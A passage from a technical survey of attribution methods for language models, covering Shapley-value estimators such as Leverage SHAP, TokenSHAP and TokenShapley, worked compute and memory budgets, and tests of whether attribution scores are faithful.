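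Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight tabular datasets, using models made of decision trees, whose exact Shapley values are available. Its error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. On the dataset with the largest errors, with 10 evaluations per input, the average relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Pairing alone reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more in every setting of one experiment, so it contributes more than the new probabilities do.

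*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) needs on the order of (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) evaluations to keep the length of the error vector below ε with probability 1 − δ, and its memory use grows linearly with n. For the same target, the 2019 bound for permutation sampling requires about (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) orders, each with n evaluations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates the error into a leading term and a remainder, which becomes negligible with on the order of n · log⁴ n samples for KernelSHAP and n · log² n for Leverage SHAP. Such results leave out constant factors, so they describe how the work grows with the length of the context but can't be used to calculate how many runs a particular prompt needs.

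### Does TokenSHAP estimate a Shapley value?

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts sampling to chatbots that return only text. It tests every subset of the prompt that leaves out a single token, plus a random sample of other subsets. The model responds to each subset, and TokenSHAP scores the response by its cosine similarity to the response to the full prompt, using TF-IDF vectors (word counts that give less weight to common words). A token's value is the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. TokenSHAP then normalizes the values.

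The difference between these two averages is not a Shapley value, because it ignores the Shapley weights for selections of different sizes. In the library example, using all eight selections and F as the score gives sentence a 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. This is its Banzhaf value, and more sampling wouldn't move it towards the Shapley value of 2. Musco and Witter note that estimating the two halves of a Shapley value separately also tends to work poorly, since each average varies much more than the difference between them.

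If the sample contains only the single deletions, the estimates rank the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out. The scores after deleting a, b and c are 8, 8 and 2, so sentence a gets (8 + 2)/2 − 8 = −3, b also gets −3 and c gets 6. For n tokens, this calculation subtracts the average leave-one-out value from each token's own and multiplies the difference by n/(n − 1). A negative value therefore no longer means that a token lowers the score, since a gets −3 even though deleting it changes nothing.

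The published pseudocode always stops after the single deletions, because it limits the total number of selections to n and the single deletions already use all of them. This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes experiments with additional selections. In those experiments, the estimates became more accurate than with single deletions alone only once the sample contained about 40% of all possible selections. For a prompt of 20 tokens, that would mean generating more than 400,000 responses. So in practice, TokenSHAP mostly provides the same information as leave-one-out, measured on the wording of new responses.

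Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, to test whether those words would get low values. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones with TokenSHAP, 0.019 higher with Llama 3's own ratings, and 0.017 higher with random values. Random values should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 gap is noise. Since that gap is about half as large as TokenSHAP's, the result is weak evidence that TokenSHAP finds irrelevant words.

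### Faster sampling on long documents

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) keeps permutation sampling but avoids much of the computation. It first estimates values for whole documents, then for the sentences in documents that score above a threshold, and then for the words in high-scoring sentences. It replaces the absent text with padding tokens.

The second saving applies when each selection requires a newly generated answer. Many selections lead to the same few answers, so TextGenSHAP stores earlier answers in a branching tree. A single forward pass can then show whether the model would produce one of them again, and the model generates an answer token by token only if it wouldn't. This gives the same answers as ordinary generation. It doesn't speed up scoring a fixed response, which already takes only one forward pass.

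The speed tests used 100 random orders, 10 documents per question and one A100 graphics processor. T5-XXL and T5-large are two sizes of the T5 language model, and T5-FiD is a version that encodes each document separately.

| Model and level of detail | Plain sampling | With the hierarchy | All savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, tokens | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |
| T5-large, tokens | 12.3 hours | 48.9 minutes | 10 minutes |
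| T5-FiD, documents | 5.25 minutes | not separate | 8.5 seconds |

For T5-FiD, some of the savings come from encoding each document once and reusing the result for every selection. Using 10 orders instead of 100 cut the time for T5-XXL to about five minutes.

Most of the reduction in computation at the token level comes from the hierarchy, but this changes the result because tokens in low-scoring documents never get their own values. The method can miss an essential fact that is repeated, because the copies split the credit and each can fall below the threshold. The values also treat decreases in an answer's probability as zero, so a token that helps in some selections and hurts in others gets too much credit, and the values needn't add up to the total.

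Enouen and colleagues also used the document values to reorder search results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5. Two versions based on the Banzhaf value scored 88.6 and 88.7, and attention weights scored 88.4, so the choice of Shapley weights made almost no difference to this ranking. On a second dataset with its original, sparser labels, the Shapley version scored 77.3, below the 80.2 of the search engine's own order.

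### Exact values from a lookup

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour lookup. For every context token, it stores an embedding of the preceding text. To explain a response token, it embeds the question and the response so far, then looks for the closest stored entries. The prediction is the token that followed the closest entry. F(S) is 1 if the prediction made using only the entries in S matches the response token, and 0 otherwise.

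Exact values are easy to compute for this F, because adding an entry can matter only if it becomes the nearest one. In the library example, suppose the two closest entries are the ones for "nine" in sentences a and b. Either is enough for a correct prediction, so each gets 1/2 and every other word gets 0, including "closes" and "Fridays", which the language model may well rely on. The values are exact for the lookup, but they describe the language model only to the extent that it copies words from similar passages.

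With Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, TokenShapley based each prediction on only the nearest entry and computed values for the ten nearest entries. On 1,319 examples from QuoteSum, where people had marked the source passage of key words, it identified the right passage for 92.5% of Llama's examples, versus 83.9% for a method that compares the model's hidden vectors. On 1,000 Natural Questions examples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417, and ContextCite's was 0.412 with 256 ablations per example.

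These tests measure how well a method finds the text that supports an answer, not the text that caused it. To test for causes on 1,000 news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. With Llama, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations; with Mistral, it fell by 1.33 and 1.48. TokenShapley looks useful for finding where a name or number appears in the context, but these results favour ContextCite for finding what the model relied on.

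### Surrogates that include interactions

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replace the linear surrogate with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The trees learn from the language model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, and ProxySPEX then converts them into a sum with one coefficient c(T) for each set of pieces T:

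F(S) = Σ c(T) · (−1)^(number of pieces that S and T share)

About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit on two tasks. The method works because interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that when a large set of words has a strong joint effect, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. Boosted trees find such patterns easily, but they did worse in simulations without this hierarchy.

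The coefficients convert directly into Shapley values:

φ(i) = −2 · Σ c(T)/(size of T), over the sets T that contain i and have an odd size

In the library example, the coefficient for sentence a alone is −1.25 and the one for all three sentences together is 0.75. The Shapley value of a is therefore −2 · (−1.25 + 0.75/3) = 2. If the surrogate missed the three-way interaction, the result would be 2.5, which is the Banzhaf value.

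ProxySPEX used between 2 · n · log₂ n and 8 · n · log₂ n masked inputs, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words. Butler and colleagues tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, on two question-answering datasets with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and on captioned images with CLIP. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear Lasso surrogate, and it matched the accuracy of its predecessor, SPEX, with about a tenth of the model runs.

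A surrogate can predict the score well on random masks and still give inaccurate Shapley values. ProxySPEX keeps each word with probability 1/2, so nearly all masks of a 256-word text keep between 100 and 156 words. Shapley values also depend on nearly empty and nearly full texts, so the trees have to extrapolate to those. Fumagalli and colleagues add that if the real score doesn't have the surrogate's form, values taken from the surrogate can stay wrong however many samples it is fitted to.

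*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) corrects this bias by computing exact Shapley values for the trees and using sampling to estimate the values of what they miss. By the additivity axiom, the sum of the two is the Shapley value of the original score. OddSHAP, the estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses the trees only to choose important interactions of odd size, then fits their coefficients in a regression with Shapley weights. They compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per piece. One problem used DistilBERT on an input of 14 pieces and allowed 1,440 evaluations:

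| Estimator | Mean squared error with DistilBERT (× 10⁻⁵) | Average rank on all eight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 5.62 |
| Fitted trees alone | 36 | 5.00 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.25 |
| Trees with sampled correction | 3.1 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.50 |

With DistilBERT, the correction reduced the trees' error more than tenfold. Leverage SHAP's error was about an eighth of permutation sampling's, and it doesn't require training a surrogate with interactions, which makes it a sensible default for contexts of a few dozen sentences. OddSHAP's advantage depends on many evaluations per piece, which are hard to run when each piece is a single token in a long document.

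## What each method costs to run

Running the model takes up most of the time in these methods, so counting the runs gives a first estimate of the compute they need. For a context of 4,000 tokens, a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, while estimating a Shapley value for every token from 473 sampled orders takes almost 1.9 million forward passes.

### Counting operations

Most of a transformer's parameters are weights in linear layers. In a forward pass, each of these weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2P operations per token, or 2PT for T tokens.

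In training, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a technical report from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, explains that each layer needs gradients with respect to both its weights and its inputs. Attribution needs only the input gradients, which take about another 2PT operations. A gradient method therefore needs about 4PT in total, compared with 6PT for a training step. Some software computes the weight gradients by default, so users may have to switch them off to avoid this extra work.

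The main thing this count leaves out is attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the forward cost per token at

2P + 2 · (layers) · (context length) · (numbers per vector)

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, attention over 4,000 tokens adds about 1 billion operations per token to the other 16 billion, or 7%. At about 61,000 tokens, it takes as many operations as everything else combined. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) calls attention the only non-negligible error in the parameter count, and notes that some other papers count twice as many operations for it. The factor of two probably comes from counting all pairs of tokens rather than only the half that a decoder needs. Attention's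 backward pass takes twice as long as its forward pass, even in attribution, because both factors in its products depend on the input.

The count also assumes that the processor is always busy. This is reasonable for thousands of tokens at once but not for a prompt of 20 tokens, where loading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so P should include only those.

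### A worked budget

The times below are for the model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 4,000 tokens, on hardware assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. They are inversely proportional to that speed. A forward pass needs 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, which takes 0.16 seconds. The table ignores attention's extra operations. It also ignores the response, since 100 tokens would add only 2.5%. The last column treats the same text as 100 sentences of 40 tokens each.

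| Method | Equivalent forward passes for n pieces | 4,000 tokens | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the response once | 1 | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| Gradient | 2 | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |
| FlashTrace with one extra hop | about 3 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| DeltaTrace | about 5 | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 40 | 6.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Linear surrogate, 256 ablations | 256 | 41 s | 41 s |
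| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 min | 16 s |
| Leverage SHAP, 10 evaluations per piece | 10n | 1.8 hours | 2.7 min |
| Permutation sampling, 473 orders | 473n | 84 hours | 2.1 hours |

The FlashTrace estimate is based on Pan and colleagues' claim that each hop takes about as much computation as a forward pass. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one reverse pass. Its estimate includes two more passes because DeltaTrace recomputes the intermediate values of both forward passes during the reverse pass.

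Using sentences instead of tokens makes leave-one-out and both Shapley estimators about 40 times faster. It doesn't speed up the gradient methods, since each backward pass covers every token. The surrogate takes the same time in both columns because the user chooses the number of ablations, but 256 ablations provide much less information about 4,000 tokens than about 100 sentences.

Longer contexts widen the gap in running time between the methods. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the time for a gradient but quadruples it for token-level leave-one-out, which then needs twice as many runs over twice as much text. *TracLLM*, a framework for tracing outputs back to passages in long contexts, cites the amount of computation that methods such as Shapley need as part of its motivation.

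The figures in the table are for ablated contexts that keep their full length, as they do with padding tokens. Deleting text instead would halve the average length of the contexts in a sampled order, reducing the 84 hours to about 42. It would also halve the surrogate's time if each piece has a 50% chance of being kept, but it would hardly change the time for leave-one-out.

Even an 84-hour run would not guarantee useful values for most tokens. Using 473 orders guarantees only that the error is below 0.5 nats. If 4,000 tokens share a total of 8 nats, the average value is 0.002 nats, far below that bound. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is useful only for tokens with unusually large values. If 100 sentences share the same total, the average is 0.08 nats, which is still below the bound.

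### What multiplies these times

The compute budget uses the log-probability of the whole response as a single score. Computing separate values for each response token makes gradient methods much slower, because each response token needs its own backward pass. For a response of 100 tokens, the time for a gradient rises from 0.32 to about 16 seconds, and the time for integrated gradients rises from 6.4 seconds to more than five minutes. Removal methods need no extra runs, because each run already scores every response token. The 4,001 runs of leave-one-out are therefore enough to measure how each context token affects each response token.

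Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token response one token at a time. The operation count gives a similar figure. At the assumed speed, a forward and backward pass over 5,000 tokens takes 0.4 seconds, so repeating it at 20 points for each of the 5,000 response tokens takes about 11 hours.

Generating a new response for each ablation, instead of scoring a fixed one, also adds time because the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each new token. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 16 GB. If the processor reads 2,000 GB per second, each new token takes at least 8 milliseconds, or 0.8 seconds for a 100-token response. Each ablation then takes 0.96 seconds instead of 0.16, and leave-one-out on every token takes 64 minutes instead of 11. Generating responses to many ablated contexts in parallel reduces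 the added time, because the processor can use each read of the weights for all of them.

If the model samples its words at random, each ablation may need several responses, and halving the noise takes four times as many. Leave-one-out on 100 sentences takes 16 seconds with a fixed response, about 97 seconds with one new response per ablation, and up to ten times that, or 16 minutes, with ten.

### Memory and access

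A fast method can still require more memory than the hardware has. During a forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass uses them again. In the example model, keeping just one vector per token from each layer takes about 1 GB for 4,000 tokens, and a backward pass may require ten times as much because each layer produces several intermediate results. To save memory, the software can store only those vectors and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, so the gradient takes 0.48 seconds instead of 0.32.

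Using more points in integrated gradients doesn't increase peak memory if the software processes them one at a time. Processing them together is faster on hardware with spare capacity, but requires storing intermediate results for every point at once.

FlashTrace uses attention weights from every layer. Storing them for 32 layers with 32 heads each would take about 33 GB at 4,000 tokens and four times as much at 8,000. Pan and colleagues report much lower figures for FlashTrace's working memory, which grows only linearly with context length, but their figures exclude the stored attention weights. They suggest recomputing the weights when needed instead of storing them, which takes extra time.

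Removal methods need little more memory than ordinary use of the model. Their runs are independent, so many processors can share them. Spreading the 4,001 runs of leave-one-out over 100 processors would cut the wait from 11 minutes to under 7 seconds, although the total computation stays the same. The runs for sampled Shapley values can be split the same way, because the software can choose all the orders before scoring any of the selections. The points of integrated gradients are also independent, but there are usually far fewer of them.

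Limited access to a model can rule out some methods, regardless of how much compute they need. Gradient methods, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace all require the model's weights or internal values, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. Removal methods can work through an interface that accepts a context with a fixed response and returns the log-probability of each response token. If the interface returns only text, users have to compare newly generated responses, which takes more compute and adds randomness.

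Through a paid interface, cost depends on the number of tokens sent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, token-level leave-one-out sends about 16 million tokens and would cost $16. Shapley sampling with 473 orders, where removed tokens are deleted, sends about 3.8 billion tokens and would cost $3,800. Treating the text as 100 sentences instead of individual tokens reduces these costs to $0.40 and about $95.

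### Published times and memory

Pan and colleagues timed FlashTrace on five A800 graphics processors with 400 GB of memory in total. They fixed the input at 100 tokens and varied the length of the response being explained. For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds. The fastest competing method, Information Flow Routes, took more than 38 minutes because it traces each response token separately.

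FlashTrace's speed advantage is smaller on shorter tasks. On questions that require combining several facts, it took 0.72 seconds, while a version that traces every reasoning token individually took 11.2 seconds. FlashTrace did 6% to 10% worse on two measures of faithfulness. By Pan and colleagues' operation counts, handling 5,000 response tokens together should reduce the main vector arithmetic more than 2,000-fold, but the measured speedup over Information Flow Routes was about 130-fold. The forward pass and moving data probably account for much of the remaining time.

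Integrated gradients and a removal method both ran out of memory on the longer texts in these tests. This was expected for integrated gradients. A removal method can run its ablations one at a time, so this one probably ran out of memory because of how the software grouped them, not because of a limit of the method.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 16 examples using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace 12.16, or about 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. With only 16 examples and three timed runs of each, the two are effectively tied on speed. DeltaTrace used less memory, peaking at 18.76 GB compared with 21.49 GB. Both figures include the model's weights, about 16 GB at two bytes each, so DeltaTrace needed roughly 3 GB of its own and FlashTrace 5 GB. DeltaTrace keeps this extra memory small by working through attention in small blocks and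 recomputing one layer at a time. The memory grows linearly with the length of the text, but the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of that length.

Pramanik and colleagues timed HETA, which combines curvature, masking and attention, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on one A100 processor. The low-rank version approximates the matrix of second derivatives using 64 directions. The windowed version also splits the text into overlapping sections of 512 tokens. For 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each, they report:

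| Version of HETA | Time for 1,000 examples | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 455 s | 53.2 GB |
| Low-rank | 330 s | 41.6 GB |
| Low-rank with windows | 245 s | 31.7 GB |

The low-rank approximation saves 27% of the time and 22% of the memory. Adding windows raises the savings to 46% and 40%. Windows help most with longer texts, although they can miss connections between distant tokens. In one comparison at 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds and the low-rank version with windows took 580. These times are for a single target token, and running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

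The absolute times are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which masks every context token in turn. At the speed assumed above, which is faster than an A100 can run, one forward pass of GPT-J over 1,024 tokens takes about 0.03 seconds. The reported time is 455 seconds for 1,000 examples, or 0.455 seconds each. That is enough for about 15 forward passes per example, but masking alone requires about 1,000. Masking 1,000 examples at the assumed speed would take nearly nine hours, or about half as long if each run reused the computation before the masked token. Estimating the curvature would take further passes. Pramanik and colleagues also report the same 455 seconds for texts of 512 tokens, although doubling the length should at least double the work.

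The relative savings from the approximations may still hold, but the absolute times are not reliable enough to plan with. In the worked budget, HETA's masking step alone would take about 11 minutes for 4,000 tokens, as long as leave-one-out.

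## Testing whether the scores are right

A fast method is useful only if its values reflect what the model relies on. Nobody has a list of correct values to check against, so researchers test the values indirectly. They delete the tokens that a method ranks highest, check whether it gives high values to evidence they planted in the text, or change something inside the model and measure the effect. The best method often differs from one test to another.

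### Why there is rarely a true answer

We can easily check whether a method calculates what its definition requires. For a short context, we can compute exact Shapley values and measure how far a sampled estimate is from them. But this doesn't show that the Shapley value was the right thing to calculate. In the library example, the leave-one-out values for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 6, while the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 4. Both sets follow correctly from the same eight scores.

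Human judgement can't show whether the scores are right either. A reader would probably mark sentences a and b as the evidence for "nine", but the model may have used only one of them. Scores that match the reader's marks are plausible but can still be unfaithful to what the model used.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests deciding in advance which questions about the model an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Which explanation is best is then a matter of fact, although several can tie. Suppose an explanation of the library example must name one sentence that, together with the question, yields the full score. Sentences a and b are equally good answers, and more precise measurement won't break the tie. The paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one.

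### Deletion curves and other tests

To draw a deletion curve, we delete all the pieces of the context one at a time, from highest value to lowest, and score the fixed response again after each deletion. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. To make different texts comparable, we rescale the scores so that the full context gets 1 and the empty context gets 0.

In the library example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both rank the question first and the two copies equally. If we break the tie by deleting a before b, the curve is:

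| Deleted so far | F | Rescaled score | Share of leave-one-out values left | Share of Shapley values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c and a | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the rescaled scores is (0.625 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3 = 0.33, where each term is the average height over one step. Researchers often call this area the RISE score, after a 2018 image-explanation method. A lower score is better. Deleting in the order a, c, b would give 0.58. Every method applied to the example so far ranks the question first, so they all get 0.33, however much their values differ.

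Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) also accounts for the sizes of the values. At each step, it adds the gap between the rescaled score and the share of positive values left, then takes the area under the new curve, where lower is better. For leave-one-out, the curve becomes 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with an area of 0.50. For the Shapley values, it becomes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with an area of 0.42. The Shapley values do better because they give some credit to the two copies, which still raise the score once the question is gone.

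Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after deleting only the top few pieces, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those pieces. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but the two goals can conflict. If only one piece is selected, the question is the better choice by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 6 nats, while deleting one copy of the fact doesn't change it. A copy of the fact is the better choice by sufficiency, because it adds 2 nats on its own, while the question alone adds nothing.

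Infidelity measures how well the values predict the effects of many deletions. It is the average squared difference between the actual fall in the score and the sum of the deleted pieces' values. Over all seven possible deletions in the library example, infidelity is 9.7 for leave-one-out and 4 for the Shapley values. Almost all of leave-one-out's error comes from deleting both copies, where it predicts no loss but the actual loss is 8 nats.

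Two other kinds of test work without deletion curves. In a recovery test, researchers hide a fact in a long text, ask the model about it, and count how many of the fact's tokens have scores near the top. This assumes that the model used the fact as they intended. In an intervention test, researchers directly change parts of the model's computation and check whether the parts with high scores have large effects.

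### What deletion tests reward

A deletion test is partly circular, because it favours methods that define importance by deletion. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable if the test measures changes in probability. Value Zeroing sets one token's representation to zero at a time and records the effect, which is nearly what the test measures. The argument applies only to the first deletion, because later steps remove tokens from a text that has already lost others, and effects measured one at a time may no longer apply.

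The choice of replacement can also favour a method. In their deletion test, Liang and colleagues mask tokens with the end-of-text token, which is also the reference input DeltaTrace uses to calculate its values. A method built around another kind of removal is tested on effects it did not measure. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should publish a ranking with its reference and value function. Readers need the same information to interpret a test result.

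Deletion also produces text unlike the model's training data. A sharp fall in the score may mean that the deleted tokens were the evidence the model used, or that removing them made the sentence ungrammatical. A sufficiency test, which keeps only the top tokens, usually leaves even stranger fragments.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan used softer versions of these tests for ReAGent. They rescale a method's values to lie between 0 and 1, then keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its value and set the rest to zero. In the sufficiency version, the output should stay close to the original. The comprehensiveness version keeps each embedding with a probability of one minus its value, so the output should change a lot.

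Huang and Chan found a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives every token a high value keeps more of the text, which helps it on the sufficiency test even if it doesn't find the right words. They correct this by raising every value to the same power, chosen so that the average value equals a target. For example, tokens with values of 0.64 and 0.36 are kept half the time on average. Taking square roots changes the values to 0.8 and 0.6, which raises the average to 70% and keeps the order the same. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

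The correction changed the rankings considerably. These are some of the sufficiency results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, where higher is better:

| Method | Average words kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
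| Random values | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Random values ranked second of eight methods in the uncorrected test but last of nine in the corrected one, which added ReAGent. Value Zeroing rose from last to second. Random values also had the lowest average sufficiency over all five datasets, with both Llama and Mistral, and no method was clearly best. ReAGent ranked second to last, but Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds to save time, far fewer than it needed in Zhao and Shan's experiments.

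Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention information, had the best average comprehensiveness score with both models. With Llama, however, its lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, and attention weights and Value Zeroing do better on average across the other four. Huang and Chan also used the same tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, which gives it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

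Another variant keeps the attention weights from the original text while the embeddings change, so the model can't redirect its attention to the words that remain. With Llama, Grad-ELLM then drops from first to seventh of nine methods on comprehensiveness. Even in the main version, most methods beat random values only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. This may mean that the methods rank the top words badly, or that the model needs more than a few words to perform the task at all.

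### Seven methods on long texts

Liang and colleagues published a larger comparison with DeltaTrace, using Qwen3-8B and 1,243 examples. In six retrieval tasks, the model had to find two, four or eight facts hidden among distractors. In four variable-tracking tasks, it had to follow a chain of assignments, such as one variable taking its value from another. The rest were mathematics problems and questions that required combining facts.

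For the deletion curves, they masked tokens in 20 steps and scored the model's reasoning and answer together. For the retrieval tasks, recall is the share of the hidden facts' tokens among the top 10% of the ranking. The variable-tracking tasks allowed 10% to 30%. The table shows unweighted averages over tasks:

| Method | Deletion area (RISE), 13 tasks | Recall, retrieval | Recall, variable tracking |
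|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one piece at a time | 0.30 | 16% | 30% |
| ReAGent | 0.33 | 12% | 30% |
| Context Length Probing | 0.30 | 15% | 32% |
| AttnLRP | 0.28 | 19% | 79% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.16 | 34% | 79% |
| FlashTrace | 0.14 | 36% | 77% |
| DeltaTrace | 0.13 | 48% | 88% |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It effectively tied with AttnLRP on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. AttnLRP ranked all the supporting facts near the top for 42 of 48 examples, and DeltaTrace did so for 41.

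Masking one piece at a time did poorly, although it uses the same kind of intervention as the deletion test. Redundancy may explain much of this. If the hidden sentence gives a number for a key, the model can often work out a masked word from the words that remain. If the fixed response repeats the number, masking the source mainly affects the first mention, as in the birth-year example. The deletion test eventually removes all the copies and clues together, and masking them separately never measures that combined effect.

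Redundancy probably doesn't explain everything. With eight queried keys, masking one piece at a time recovered only 1% of the evidence. A random ranking would recover about 10%, because the test selects a tenth of the tokens. Masking other tokens must therefore have had larger effects than masking the evidence. Even DeltaTrace recovered only 14% on this task, barely better than chance.

The recovery and deletion tests also rank the methods differently. On the three tasks with several queried keys, DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace, but FlashTrace had lower RISE scores. AttnLRP recovered slightly more evidence than FlashTrace on the variable-tracking tasks, but its average RISE score there was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for FlashTrace. Part of the difference comes from the setup, since the variable-tracking recovery test covers only the answer, while the deletion test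 also covers the reasoning. FlashTrace also used three extra hops for recovery and one for deletion.

Liang and colleagues compared only DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. DeltaTrace had lower RISE scores on 9 of 13 tasks and lower MAS scores on 12, so its advantage over FlashTrace is reasonably consistent, even though the test uses its own reference input.

Shilpika and colleagues ran a much smaller comparison in May 2026, with seven short prompts and six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. They tested their method, which averages over all possible replacements for a token, against gradient times input, a gradient method based on Shapley values, LIME, leave-one-out and ReAGent. They evaluated the methods on infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve. They report that their method did better than the others or came close in most cases.

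This is weak evidence for the method. There are only 42 combinations of model and prompt, with one response per generation method for each, and ReAGent has no results on Llama because the software failed. The deletion test also replaces tokens instead of removing them, which suits a method that averages over replacements. The results don't contradict those of Liang and colleagues, because prompts of one to four sentences contain less repetition than long documents, so methods that change one token at a time should do relatively better on them.

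### When methods agree with each other

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether methods that give similar values are right. They used features inside GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from 116 of these features whether a film review was positive, then explained its predictions with Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

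The three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. To measure each feature's effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was only about 0.28 for Shapley values and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input. When they took direction into account, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

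The values describe the small network, but the effects come from GPT-2's own output, so these results don't show that the methods explained the network wrongly. A second experiment replaced the network with a linear classifier, for which all three methods give identical, exact values. Their correlation with the direction of the effects in GPT-2 was still only −0.05, so in that case the mismatch must come from the difference between the classifier and GPT-2. The study also covers internal features instead of tokens, in one layer of one small model on one task, so it doesn't show how faithful token values are in current models.

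Agreement between methods does not show that their scores are right, because methods can agree by sharing assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so some agreement between methods that satisfy the same axioms is to be expected. In the library example, leave-one-out and the gradient both give each copy of the fact a score of zero, so their agreement would have been misleading.

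Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the values identified the changed features fairly well, with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, the score was only 0.52, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads across many features, in changes too small to detect individually.

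### Plausible values from a random network

An attribution can look convincing even if the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

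*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews earlier results in AI, including a 2018 finding that gradient-based heatmaps for image models can remain plausible after the model's weights are replaced with random ones. The paper also runs its own test with a randomly initialized BERT model and 300 film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors predicted the reviews' sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, although BERT itself had not been trained.

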